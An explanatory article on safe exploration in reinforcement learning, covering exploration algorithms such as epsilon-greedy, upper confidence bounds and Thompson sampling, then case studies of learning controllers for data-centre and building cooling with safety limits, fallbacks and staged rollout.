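# Safe exploration for learning agents: bounds, simulators and limits on how agents shape their own data

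## Why a learning agent must try actions that look wrong

Safe exploration means letting a machine learn by trial and error while keeping the errors tolerable. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions instead of from examples prepared by people. Exploration means taking actions that do not look best on present information, in order to learn what they do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists safe exploration among five practical problems concerning accidents in machine learning and describes it as arguably the most studied of the five.

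"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates the problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should never push a wet mop into an electrical outlet. A program that starts out knowing nothing about electricity can't tell which of these actions is dangerous, because it has tried neither.

### States, actions and rewards

The agent is the program that controls the robot. The state at any moment includes where the robot is, which floors are dirty and how much charge the battery holds. The agent picks an action, such as driving forward or scrubbing. The state then changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that here measures how much dirt has been removed. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent learns by changing its policy to increase the total reward.

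The standard mathematical form of this arrangement is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of each next state and each reward, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The state therefore has to include everything that affects what happens next. For example, if a floor dries more slowly after two moppings, the state has to include the number of moppings.

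The agent has to explore because it does not know all the probabilities. If it did, it could calculate the best policy by working backwards from the last step, as Foster and Rakhlin (2023) explain in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*.

### Two ways to mop

The smallest example has one state and two actions. Suppose the robot can mop by technique A, which cleans the floor with probability 0.5, or technique B, which cleans it with probability 0.6. A clean floor earns a reward of 1 and a dirty one earns 0. The agent tries each technique once and then follows the greedy rule, which is to use whichever technique has the higher average reward so far.

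With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, A works on its one trial and B fails, leaving A's average at 1 and B's at 0. A's average will later sink towards 0.5, but it can never fall to 0 because it includes a success. B's average will stay at 0 unless the agent tries B again. The agent therefore mops with technique A forever, never gets the experience that would correct its estimate of B, and earns 0.1 less per step on average than it would with B.

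The same problem arises with other numbers. Foster and Rakhlin describe a case in which one option always gives a reward of one half and the other gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4. The greedy learner settles permanently on the worse option with probability 1/4. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) ran 10,000 simulations with three options whose success rates were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Some greedy learners tried the 0.7 option first, succeeded twice, and stayed with it because even when its average fell to 0.7, it was still above the 0.5 they assumed for untried options.

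Now suppose the agent chooses at random on 10% of steps and greedily on the rest. Half of the random choices fall on B, so even while A leads, the agent tries B about once in twenty steps, or about 50 times in the first thousand. B's average climbs towards 0.6, A's settles near 0.5, and the greedy choice eventually switches to B. The random choices continue after the switch, and half of them fall on A, at a loss of 0.1 each. The long-run loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005 per step.

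A greedy agent stuck on A loses twenty times as much as an agent that explores at random. Averaged over all greedy agents, including those that don't get stuck, the loss is at least 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 per step, four times the loss from random exploration. Yet each trial of B looks like a mistake on the evidence the agent has at the time.

The usual measure of a learner's performance is regret, the gap between the best option's average reward and the chosen option's, summed over every step. The stuck agent's regret after T steps is about 0.1 × T. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

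### Random trials, optimism and Thompson sampling

The 10% rule is an instance of epsilon-greedy exploration, where epsilon is the fraction of random choices. With a fixed epsilon, regret still grows in proportion to T, but with a smaller factor. Foster and Rakhlin work out the best epsilon for a run of known length. With K options and T steps, random choices add at most epsilon × T to regret. They also give each option about epsilon × t / K trials by step t, so the estimates have an error of roughly the square root of K / (epsilon × t). Raising epsilon therefore improves the estimates but wastes more steps on random choices. The two losses balance when epsilon is about the cube root of K / T, and regret then grows as T to the power 2/3.

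A plainer fault of epsilon-greedy is that it never rules out an option. Russo and colleagues describe an agent with three options. It has tried two of them a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with 2 successes. Another trial of the 400-success option is nearly useless, because the agent can be practically certain that the 600-success option is better, but the third option might well be the best. Epsilon-greedy still divides its random trials equally among all three.

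One remedy is optimism about the unknown. The upper confidence bound method gives each option a range that very probably contains its true average, then picks the option whose range has the highest top. The width of the range shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so quadrupling the trials halves it. In the mopping example, A's range narrows each time the robot uses A, while B's stays wide after its one failure, until the top of B's range is higher than A's and the robot tries B again. Each choice either earns a good reward or narrows a range that was too wide, and the second can happen only a limited number of times. R-max, an algorithm for full Markov decision processes, applies the same principle by treating any action it has not tried enough as though it led to the highest possible reward.

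Thompson sampling was proposed in 1933 for allocating patients in clinical trials. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each option's true success rate. At every step it draws one rate from each distribution, picks the option with the highest draw, and updates that option's distribution with the result. The agent therefore picks each option in proportion to the chance that it is the best. For the three options just described, Russo and colleagues give selection probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, where 0.18 is for the option the agent has tried five times. In the mopping example, if the agent initially considers all success rates equally likely, then after A succeeds and B fails, it picks B next with probability 1/6.

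Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling do much better than random trials in long runs. By Foster and Rakhlin's bounds, when a run becomes a thousand times longer, regret grows a thousandfold with a fixed epsilon and a hundredfold with the best-tuned one. With upper confidence bounds it grows about 32-fold, the square root of a thousand, ignoring logarithmic factors. Thompson sampling achieves a similar rate on average over the problems the agent expected to meet. Foster and Rakhlin also prove that no algorithm can improve on this square-root rate in the worst case. When trying one option reveals nothing about the others, the agent has to try them all, including the bad ones.

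### A lock with twenty settings

In the mopping example, one random choice is enough to learn something, but many tasks give a reward only after a long run of correct actions. Suppose the office has a polishing machine that starts only if the robot sets twenty switches correctly in order, each up or down. A wrong setting ends the attempt, and the robot gets a reward only when the machine runs. If the robot sets the switches at random, it succeeds with probability (1/2)^20, about once in a million attempts.

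Researchers call this problem a combination lock, and *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces it back at least to Koenig and Simmons. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that stores, for every action in every state, an estimate of the reward still to come. If these estimates start at zero, then on a lock they all stay at zero until the agent happens to enter the whole correct sequence, and until then epsilon-greedy has no basis for preferring one action to another. The problem is worse if the correct settings carry a small penalty, such as using a little battery charge, because the greedy choice is then the wrong setting. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) points out that in locks of this kind greedy actions undo the progress made by random ones, so epsilon-greedy probably does worse than acting entirely at random. With 10% random choices and a greedy choice that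 is always wrong, the agent sets each switch correctly with probability 0.05, and all twenty about once in 10^26 attempts.

A planning agent needs far fewer attempts. If it fails at the third switch, it can infer that the other setting is correct there. On the next attempt it sets the first three correctly and guesses at the fourth. Each failure settles at least one switch, so there are at most twenty failures, and ten on average. Besides remembering what it has learned, the agent must keep following a sequence that has never yet produced a reward. An optimistic agent does this because it assigns a high reward to whatever lies at the untested end.

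*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) defines deep exploration as choosing an action for what it will allow the agent to learn several steps later. In its example, a diver moves through a grid of N by N cells with a chest in the far corner. Each step towards the chest slightly reduces the diver's reward. The chest is equally likely to hold treasure or a bomb, and the diver can find out which only by opening it. An agent that maximises expected reward never goes to the chest, and neither does one that explores only for what the next step will reveal. Random exploration takes about 2^N attempts to learn the best policy, while an optimistic agent learns it within N attempts and an agent using a form of Thompson sampling can expect to learn it within 2N.

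The lock shows that random exploration can fail completely, but not how often real tasks resemble locks. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used plain epsilon-greedy on seven video games, lowering epsilon from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames, and beat all earlier methods on six. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* aims to identify the properties of an environment that make random exploration sufficient. Osband and colleagues suspect that crude exploration is one reason the well-known game-playing systems needed so much data. Foster and Rakhlin think it is still unclear how much deliberate exploration matters in practice, and in which domains, particularly now that learning often starts from a powerful pre-trained model.

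### The policy chooses the data

After a thousand steps, the stuck mopping agent has 999 records of technique A and one of technique B. Neither a better statistical method nor another million records gathered the same way would help it. The problem is the data distribution, meaning how often each kind of situation, action and outcome appears in the data the agent learns from. In ordinary supervised learning, the data is collected beforehand and the learner cannot affect it. Here, the policy produces the data that shapes the next policy, which then produces the next batch.

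Mnih and colleagues use a video game to show how an agent's choices shape its training data. If moving left looks best, the training samples come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen, and if the preference flips to the right, so do the samples. They warned that this feedback could leave the agent stuck in a poor solution or make its estimates diverge. To counter this, they stored past experience and trained on random samples of it, which averages the training data over many earlier policies. This reduces the swings in the data, but it cannot provide examples of an action that none of those policies took.

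How an agent explores therefore determines which situations and actions appear in its data, and how often. In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) argue for treating exploration as the problem of what data to learn from. They extend this to systems trained on fixed collections of text or images, which in their view do no exploring. One can accept the narrower point about data without accepting their larger thesis about general intelligence. Records of a system running normally show little about what would happen if it ran differently, and a model fitted to them can mislead badly, as engineers found at a cooling plant.

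### What changes outside games

The case for exploration so far rests on two assumptions. Foster and Rakhlin keep every reward between 0 and 1, so the agent can lose at most one unit in a single trial, and in their multi-step problems each attempt starts afresh. A video game satisfies both assumptions. Amodei and colleagues observe that the worst an Atari agent can suffer is losing some score or taking some damage from an enemy. But a robot helicopter that flies into the ground can't start again, and an industrial controller can damage far more than itself. Some states are traps, meaning that an agent that enters one can never again do as well as it could have before. For an agent that may fall into a trap, low regret per step in the long run is no reassurance, because the agent may be trapped before then.

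None of the usual exploration rules is designed to avoid such outcomes. Suppose the cleaning robot has ten actions to choose from beside an outlet, and one of them is to insert the mop. With epsilon at 10%, it inserts the mop on about 1% of the steps it spends there, and continues at that rate after learning that this is a bad idea. With R-max, the robot would insert the mop deliberately, because R-max treats an untried action as the best possible one until the robot has evidence to the contrary.

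Amodei and colleagues add that coherent exploration, which follows one consistent plan for a long time, could do more harm than random actions. They offered this as a possibility and reported no experiment, but the lock shows why they may be right. If the twenty switches guarded a hazard instead of a reward, the random agent would reach it about once in a million attempts, and the planning agent would reach it by its twenty-first attempt at the latest. In Osband and colleagues' grid, the chest holds a bomb half the time, and the agents that learn fastest are the ones that go straight to it and open it. Random exploration is dangerous mainly where the harm is one action away, while planned exploration can also reach harms that only a long, purposeful sequence of actions could cause. Improving an agent's exploration can therefore make it less safe.

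A little prior knowledge greatly reduces this problem. In Amodei and colleagues' example, a person who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know very little about them to see which is safer. Engineers often hand-code such knowledge. They might program a helicopter to stop what it is doing and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. Nobody can write the full list for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation.

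### Six routes proposed in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out six more general routes to safe exploration. They are best read as a record of what looked promising in 2016, when much of it had not yet been tried with deep neural networks. The later cases test versions of these ideas.

Risk-sensitive objectives change what the agent tries to maximise. Instead of maximising expected total reward, the agent might maximise its worst-case result, keep the probability of a very bad result small, or be penalised for results that vary widely. Amodei and colleagues saw no obstacle in principle to using some of these methods with deep networks, but at the time nobody had tested them that way. The agent also has to estimate an action's risk before it can avoid it. If it has never taken the action, it has no outcomes to base an estimate on, so it must generalise from similar actions or be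 told the risk.

Demonstrations and simulation both reduce how much an agent has to explore in the real world. An agent given demonstrations starts from recordings of an expert, which it either imitates or uses to infer what the expert was trying to achieve. If it still has to learn more, it can treat the expert's behaviour as a baseline and stray from it only a little. The recordings, however, contain no data on situations the expert never entered. Simulated exploration moves the trials into a model of the world, so that mistakes do no harm outside it. Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would always be necessary, because no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly (the difference between how a simulator and the real system behave is now called the sim-to-real gap). They suggested that an agent might learn in simulation what is dangerous and then explore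 more cautiously in reality.

Bounded exploration lets the agent experiment freely, but only among actions or states whose worst outcome is known to be tolerable. A quadcopter high above the ground can try almost anything, since a person or another controller has time to rescue it. With a model of the system, the agent can also check beforehand whether an action would carry it out of the safe region. Amodei and colleagues mention that "safe" might mean that the agent can always reverse what it has done, that a huge loss is very unlikely, or that a separate measure of safety stays within its limits with high probability. An agent could meet one of these definitions and fail another.

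Trusted policy oversight is a similar approach. The designers supply a controller they trust and a model of the environment, and the agent may take any action from which that controller could recover. For example, a helicopter may dive as long as the controller could still pull out. Safety depends on the model correctly predicting the height at which pulling out becomes impossible.

Human oversight uses a person instead of a controller to approve or refuse actions that might be unsafe. Amodei and colleagues expected that an agent might take too many exploratory actions for people to check, or take them too fast for people to judge. To refer only the risky actions to the overseer, the agent would have to recognise which ones are risky, and this is a large part of what it has yet to learn. It would also need something safe to do while it waits for an answer, which is much easier for a robot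 on an office floor than for a helicopter in the air.

All six routes deal with the damage a trial may do, but none deals with how exploration shapes the data an agent collects. The same loop that leaves a mopping robot with one record of technique B can also change people when the data comes from them.

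## Cooling systems: random trials within fixed limits

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which a data centre has to remove. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put cooling at 30 to 40% of the energy used in a large data centre. Cooling is well suited to bounded exploration because operators usually know a range of fan speeds and valve openings at which nothing goes badly wrong. A learning program can experiment within that range, and a poor choice should only waste some power or warm an aisle slightly.

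Lazic, Lu and colleagues at Google (2018) ran random trials within fixed limits on the cooling system of a working server floor. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, they report that after a few hours of these trials, their program could run the cooling more cheaply than the existing controllers did.

The floor had dozens of air handling units. Each one blows hot air from the servers across pipes of chilled water and sends the cooled air into the "cold aisles", from which the servers draw it in. A controller can change each unit's fan speed and how far its chilled-water valve opens. It has to keep the cold aisles near a target temperature, and the air pressure near a target that keeps cool air flowing over the servers. Previously, each unit had its own hand-tuned controller that responded only to nearby sensors, so some units could end up almost idle while others ran at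 full capacity to compensate.

### A random walk with two limits

The learning controller started with a model that predicted no change in the floor, whatever the settings. To get data for a better one, it changed every fan speed and valve opening at random every 30 seconds. The rule for each setting was:

u[t + 1] = max(u_min, min(u_max, u[t] + v)), with v drawn evenly from the numbers between −Δ and Δ.

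Here u[t] is the current setting, u_min and u_max are the ends of the safe range, and Δ is the largest change allowed in one step. The rule therefore has two action bounds, one on the setting and one on how fast it may change.

Suppose a fan may run between 40% and 90% of full speed and may change by at most 5 points per step. The fan is at 88% and the controller draws a change of +4. That would take it to 92%, above the ceiling, so the fan goes to 90%. If the next draw is −3, it goes to 87%. The controller draws separately for the unit's valve and for every other fan and valve on the floor.

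Lazic and colleagues chose the safe range using records of past operation. They capped each change because large changes may wear out the hardware over time. The cap also slows exploration. Over three hours, or 360 steps, a fan with a cap of 5 points would typically drift about 55 points if it had no floor or ceiling, enough to cover the whole range from 40% to 90%. With a cap of 1 point, it would drift only about 11 points and would need 25 times as long to drift as far.

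The random draws are informative because they don't depend on the temperature, the server load or anything else on the floor. If an aisle tends to cool after a fan speeds up, it can't be because the controller sped up the fan in response to something that was going to cool the aisle anyway.

Both limits apply to the settings, not to the resulting temperatures. A peer reviewer of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* asked whether the group was only limiting step size or also monitoring temperatures at critical points. The published paper describes the range and the cap, but no rule for stopping the trials if an aisle gets too warm. It describes the exploration as safe but doesn't report how often temperatures strayed from acceptable levels during the trials.

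The trials are assumed to be safe for the servers because the records show that the floor stayed cool at these settings before. This inference is weaker for combinations of settings, since every fan may have run at 40% at some time without all of them ever having done so together. Random trials are unlikely to produce that combination, because when dozens of units vary independently, some will be high while others are low. But a planner designed to save power might select it.

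### Re-planning every 30 seconds

The trials supplied data for a linear model, which forecasts each sensor reading as a weighted sum of recent readings and settings:

x[t] = A₁x[t−1] + … + A₅x[t−5] + B₁u[t−1] + … + B₅u[t−5] + C d[t−1].

The list x holds the temperatures and pressures, u holds the fan speeds and valve openings, and d holds the servers' power draw and the incoming water temperature, which the controller can't change. The controller learns the weights in A, B and C. The model uses data from the last five 30-second steps, or two and a half minutes.

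In a linear model, raising a fan speed by 10 points always has twice the effect of raising it by 5. Real air and water don't behave this way, but Lazic and colleagues found the approximation good enough in the range where the floor operates. They also reduced the number of weights to learn by predicting each cold-aisle temperature from at most the six closest units and by sharing weights between parts of the floor with the same layout. Without these simplifications, a few hours of data would probably not have been enough to train the model.

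Once it has a model, the controller searches for the sequence of settings with the lowest predicted penalty over the next several steps. The penalty is a weighted sum of the squared distance of each temperature and pressure from its target and the squared amount by which each fan and valve exceeds its minimum. The safe range and the cap on changes still apply. The controller carries out only the first step of the plan, then reads the sensors and plans again 30 seconds later. Engineers call this model-predictive control. Because the controller replans from new readings, it can correct for a bad forecast before the error has had long to build up.

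The model keeps learning during this phase, but the controller adds a new reading to the training data only if the forecast missed it by more than twice the usual error. If it added every reading, days of steady running would swamp the few hours of varied data from the trials.

### Three hours of trials against a week of records

To test whether the random trials were worthwhile, Lazic and colleagues trained the same kind of model on three datasets and let each model control the floor's cooling for about a day. They compared the cost of fan power and water at the times and places where temperature and pressure were close to target.

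| Training data | Length | Average cost when on target | Share of readings on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random trials within the safe range | 3 hours | 110.2 | 85.8% |
| Ordinary operation under the old controllers | 1 week | 117.9 | 77.2% |
| Acting on the current best estimate, within the safe range | 3 hours | 140.4 | 87.9% |

The week of ordinary operation contained 56 times as much data as the trials, yet the model trained on it cost 7% more to run and missed its targets more often. Lazic and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that the old controllers held the air leaving each unit at a fixed number of degrees above the water entering it. Suppose that number was 2, and that the controller opened the valve further whenever warmer water arrived. The records would then show air 2 degrees warmer than the water whether the valve was at 30% or at 70%. The rule "air temperature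 equals water temperature plus 2" would fit every record and give the valve no effect. A planner using that rule would predict that closing the valve saves water and still keeps the air cool. The second reason is that when the readings hardly vary, a model can do well by forecasting no change. More weeks of the same records would not correct either mistake.

The third dataset came from a controller that always chose the settings that looked best on the data so far. It covered a wider range of settings than the ordinary records did, but every setting was a response to the sensor readings, so the effects of the settings and the readings were still hard to separate. This controller resembles the greedy mopping robot, which never tests whether its estimate of the other technique is wrong. The model trained on this dataset held the targets slightly more often than the one trained on random trials,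 at 27% higher cost.

Each model was tested for only one day, and the incoming water was warmer on the third model's day. The breakdown by water temperature and server load suggests that this difference doesn't explain the ranking. The model trained on random trials had the lowest cost in all four combinations of cooler or warmer water and lower or higher load. With cooler water and a lower load, for example, its cost was 84.3, compared with 94.4 and 99.6 for the other two models.

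The cost difference between the first two models is less certain. When Lazic and colleagues averaged over all readings, including those off target, the costs were almost equal, at 115.9 and 116.6. They warn against comparing these averages directly, because the second model was further from its targets. Still, the averages suggest that random trials improved control more than they reduced costs.

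The group ran the new controller for a day with the same kind of temperature target as the old controllers, and compared the results with a week under the old ones. The squared quantity that the planner minimises averaged 116.7 with the new controller and 142.2 with the old ones, although it was lower with the old controllers when the water was cool and the load low. The new controller reduced the monetary cost by 6%, or by about 9% when it regulated the cold aisles directly.

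### Ten networks and a pessimistic forecast

The controller on Google's floor stopped exploring after a few hours, and Lazic and colleagues left open how it might resume if conditions drifted. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live tests of a later system, BCOOLER, which explored for as long as it ran. DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems, ran the tests at a university and in a building containing shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

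At both sites BCOOLER controlled the plant that chills water for the building. An action consisted of twelve settings, such as water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps to run. The group had no accurate simulator of either plant, so the program had to learn from the plants' records and from its own experience. Every five minutes it chose an action in four steps:

1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy every limit on actions. Most of them lie close to the current settings, with a few further away.
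2. Ten neural networks forecast, for each combination, the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each restricted sensor will reach.
3. It discards any combination whose pessimistic forecast breaks a limit. The pessimistic forecast is the average of the ten forecasts, shifted towards the limit by their standard deviation, which measures how much the networks disagree.
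4. On 95% of occasions it picks the remaining combination with the lowest pessimistic energy forecast. On the other 5% it explores, drawing at random but favouring combinations with a low optimistic forecast.

The ten networks have the same design and learn from the same data, but each starts from different random weights and receives the data in a different order. They tend to agree about situations that are common in the data and disagree about rare ones. Suppose the water must not exceed 45°F. For one combination, the networks forecast 44.2 on average with a spread of 0.5, which gives a pessimistic forecast of 44.7, so BCOOLER keeps the combination. For another, the average is 44.0 with a spread of 1.5, which gives a pessimistic forecast of 45.5, so BCOOLER discards the combination even though its average is lower.

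When its networks disagree about a combination's energy use, BCOOLER is normally less likely to choose that combination, but more likely to when it is exploring. If the networks predict that combination C will use 500 kilowatts, with a spread of 10, and combination D 510, with a spread of 40, BCOOLER normally adds the spread, compares 510 with 550, and picks C. When it explores, it subtracts the spread, compares 490 with 470, and is more likely to pick D. It makes a decision every five minutes and explores about 14 times a day. It retrains the networks daily, so the results of these trials soon affect its forecasts.

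This is a safer form of the epsilon-greedy rule, because BCOOLER chooses randomly only among combinations that have passed the checks. If the limits on actions exclude a hazardous setting, BCOOLER can't choose it.

The checks on outcomes are weaker because they depend on the forecasts. The margin is only one standard deviation, so even if the spread described the networks' errors exactly and those errors followed a bell curve, an action right at the edge of what BCOOLER allows would break the limit about one time in six. All ten networks also learn from the same records, so their forecasts can agree and still be wrong.

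### When the forecasts ignored the settings

BCOOLER's networks made a mistake of this kind. The available records covered less than a year of operation under the plant's old controller, a fixed set of rules that always responded to the same conditions in the same way. Many settings never changed. Luo and colleagues found that the networks often ignored the settings completely and based their forecasts on the weather, the load and other readings. These forecasts were accurate on the old records but useless for choosing between two settings, because the networks forecast the same result for both.

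An ordinary accuracy score could not reveal this, so the group wrote tests based on what engineers knew about the plant. For example, at a load of about 200 tons (a unit of cooling), two chillers use more energy than one, while at 800 tons they use less. The test takes a real record, changes only the number of chillers, and checks whether the forecast moves in the right direction by about the right amount. With early versions of the networks, the forecast did not change at all. The group eventually tested a few dozen such relationships and used the combined score as the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

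Two changes helped. Luo and colleagues first cut the inputs from 176 sensor readings to 50, which made the networks rely more on the settings, though it sometimes made the forecasts less accurate on the old records. The networks still failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use, so they were trained only on data that BCOOLER itself had produced, leaving out about ten times as much data from the old rules. This fits what happened on Google's server floor, where a model learned more from three hours of varied data than from a week of routine data. But Luo and colleagues had no time to test each change separately, so they can't say how much the second one contributed.

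### Three months of alternating days

Weather and building use affect energy consumption far more than a better controller does, so comparing consumption before and after a switch would reveal little about the controller. At each site, BCOOLER and the old rules controlled the plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and loads. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The old rules were a strong baseline because engineers had tuned them for the test.

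The savings were larger in cool weather and at low loads, when the plant had spare capacity and BCOOLER had more options. They also grew during the test. This may be because BCOOLER learned from its trials, but the team was fixing software at the same time and the weather was turning cooler.

BCOOLER had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on outcomes. It could guarantee the action constraints by checking each setting before sending it, but not the outcome constraints, because outcomes also depend on the weather and on what people in the building do. Luo and colleagues report that BCOOLER kept within the outcome constraints most of the time and broke them about as often as the old rules did. Some violations under both controllers occurred because the limits were too tight, so the violation rates don't directly measure harm.

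The old rules also served as the fallback policy. Control returned to them automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or could find no permitted action. Either company could also switch BCOOLER off by hand. The building's management system applied its own safety checks and could alter an action before passing it to the equipment.

### Writing down the limits

The method depends on someone knowing what the limits should be. For a single fan, this may be easy. At the two commercial sites, setting the limits took long discussions with Trane and the building managers. The managers could judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance, let alone as inequalities. One temperature limit used nested minimum and maximum functions of six other quantities, some of which changed over time.

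The first lists were too strict. Sometimes the constraints contradicted one another and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. At other times, the old rule-based controller took good actions that BCOOLER was not allowed to take. Luo and colleagues found these errors by noticing empty lists of actions and comparing the two controllers' decisions. A missing constraint is harder to find because it produces no empty list, and nobody may notice it until exploration leads to the situation it should have ruled out.

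A correct limit can also become wrong as sensors drift. In one case, the temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main sensor that the constraint referred to. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F to get water at the permitted 45°F. A fixed cap of 45°F on the chiller's setting would have been needlessly strict. If the chiller's sensor had read too low instead, the same cap would have let the water get too warm.

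Tight limits also reduce the savings, though perhaps not by much. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, modelled the cooling of the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The best combination of water flow and temperature saved 30.1% of cooling energy in the model when equipment could change instantly, and 27.8% when its rate of change was limited. The calculation assumes a controller that already has a good model. If the controller is still exploring, a rate limit also slows its collection of varied data.

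### Safe steps that add up

Some actions cause harm later than a short-term prediction covers. BCOOLER was not supposed to switch a chiller on and off more than once every two hours, but its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. It could have turned off a chiller that seemed unnecessary and then been unable to turn it back on when the building warmed up. Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules for this decision instead of the networks.

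*Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which every step looks safe until exceeding the limit can no longer be avoided. The research came out of Google's data centre cooling, and several of the researchers also worked on the server floor experiment. In the example, a temperature x must not exceed 1, and a second quantity y can be pictured as heat that has not yet reached the sensor. At each step, the new x is the old y plus half the old x, and the new y is the controller's choice, u.

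When x = 0.5 and y = 0, a check that looks one step ahead would approve u = 1, because the temperature x falls to 0.25, well within the limit. But the action also raises y to 1, so on the next step x is 0.125 + 1 = 1.125, which is over the limit, and by then the controller can't prevent it.

The same system shows how an action can be safe once but unsafe when repeated. If the controller chooses u = 0.6 once and 0 afterwards, x peaks at 0.725. If it keeps choosing 0.6, x rises from 0.25 to 0.725, 0.96 and then 1.08. From the same starting point, x never exceeds 1 under any sequence of values up to 0.5. A range is therefore safe only if every sequence of actions drawn from it is safe. A range taken from records of past operation doesn't automatically meet this standard, because the old controller may have used the extreme settings only briefly.

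### Growing the range from one safe setting

Lu and colleagues also propose a way to find a safe range when there are no past records. Operators must know one action that is safe to apply continuously. In a data centre, they can usually run the fans and chilled water at very high levels, which is expensive but keeps the aisles cool. The controller explores a small region around this action, uses the data to improve a linear model, and then calculates how far it can extend the region.

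To decide this, the controller considers every model within a distance ε of its best estimate, since these are the models reasonably consistent with the data. The range is safe if the temperature stays within its limit even under the worst of these models and the worst sequence of actions in the range. For a single step, the worst case is the forecast plus ε times the length of the vector of current readings and settings. Suppose the limit is 1, the forecast is 0.9, the length is 3 and ε is 0.05. The worst case is then 1.05, so the controller cannot take the action. Because ε is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, four times as much data halves it to 0.025. This lowers the worst case to 0.975, and the controller can take the action.

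For longer sequences, the calculation is much harder. Lu and colleagues derived a formula that covers the worst case, but it is so conservative that they searched for the worst case numerically instead. Such a search may miss the worst case, making the permitted range too wide. In their experiments, they required only the average temperature to stay within the limit, so individual runs could exceed it. They tested the method on a simplified model of one of Google's cooling units. The controller learned more from the same amount of data when it could explore around several safe actions instead of one.

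On the real floor a year later, the group used a fixed range based on historical data and mentioned gradual expansion only as an option where such data is missing. Operators have widened the range in less formal ways. Gamble and Gao (2018) describe BCOOLER's predecessor, which ran the cooling in several of Google's own data centres, in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. They deliberately confined it to a narrow set of operating conditions, accepting smaller savings, and planned to relax the limits as the technology matured. Over nine months, its savings relative to past performance rose from 12% to about 30%, while its training data grew severalfold. This comparison did not use alternating days, as the BCOOLER tests did, so some of the improvement may have other causes.

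### Learning from logs in production

If a data centre refuses random trials, the alternative is offline learning, in which a program learns a policy from existing records without exploring. Experience on Google's floor and with BCOOLER suggests that this should work badly. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) again describes records from routine, rule-based control as low in diversity and narrow in coverage.

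Zhan and colleagues nevertheless used offline learning successfully in a commercial data centre in China. They trained their program without a simulator, using 15 months of records from one server room (about 140,000 readings) and 20 months from another (about 180,000). During 2024 the program ran cooling units in the two rooms for more than 2,000 hours. It improved the cooling system's energy efficiency by 14 to 21% compared with conventional controllers, and they observed no breach of the temperature limits.

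Part of the explanation is that they built in knowledge that the records don't contain. Their model includes a map of which cooling units affect which sensors. They also required its forecasts to be consistent when run backwards in time, as the basic laws of physics are. When they removed this requirement in a small test facility, energy efficiency got much worse. The training also penalises the policy for choosing settings far from those in the records, which keeps it to settings where the model's forecasts are based on some evidence.

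The program also had a soft limit on how quickly it could change settings. Each setting it sent was the average of its last five choices. If it had been choosing 40% for a fan and then chose 60%, the fan would go to 44% first and reach 60% only if the program chose 60% five times in a row.

The data centre's operator widened the program's control one group of machines at a time. At first the program could control only 4 of the cooling units in each room, while conventional controllers ran the rest. After good results it was given 6, and finally all 10 or 11. Limiting the number of units limits the harm from an error in the program, because the remaining units can make up for some of the lost cooling, and nobody has to know the exact safe range for each setting. *LC-Opt*, a 2025 benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes an even more gradual introduction, in which a program runs first on a small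 physical test system, then in "shadow mode", where it receives live readings but operators only log its decisions, and then on a non-critical part of the plant. Shadow mode is free of risk, but it can't show what the program's unusual actions would have done, because nobody carries them out.

A controller trained offline can still be unsafe. Zhan and colleagues compared several methods in their test facility with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used offline method, did poorly at keeping the temperature within its limit. Their own method stayed within the limit throughout, and they report that it also outperformed a version of the controller from Google's server floor. However, with only one cooling unit in the room, that controller couldn't coordinate many units, which was one of its main advantages.

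Meta's program explores in a physics model of the building, starting from real past conditions, instead of in live trials. According to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), the company judged that a policy learned online might overheat the servers or breach service requirements. In a pilot that began in 2021, the policy trained in simulation cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4%. This approach requires a good model of the building, which the teams behind BCOOLER and the Chinese system did not have.

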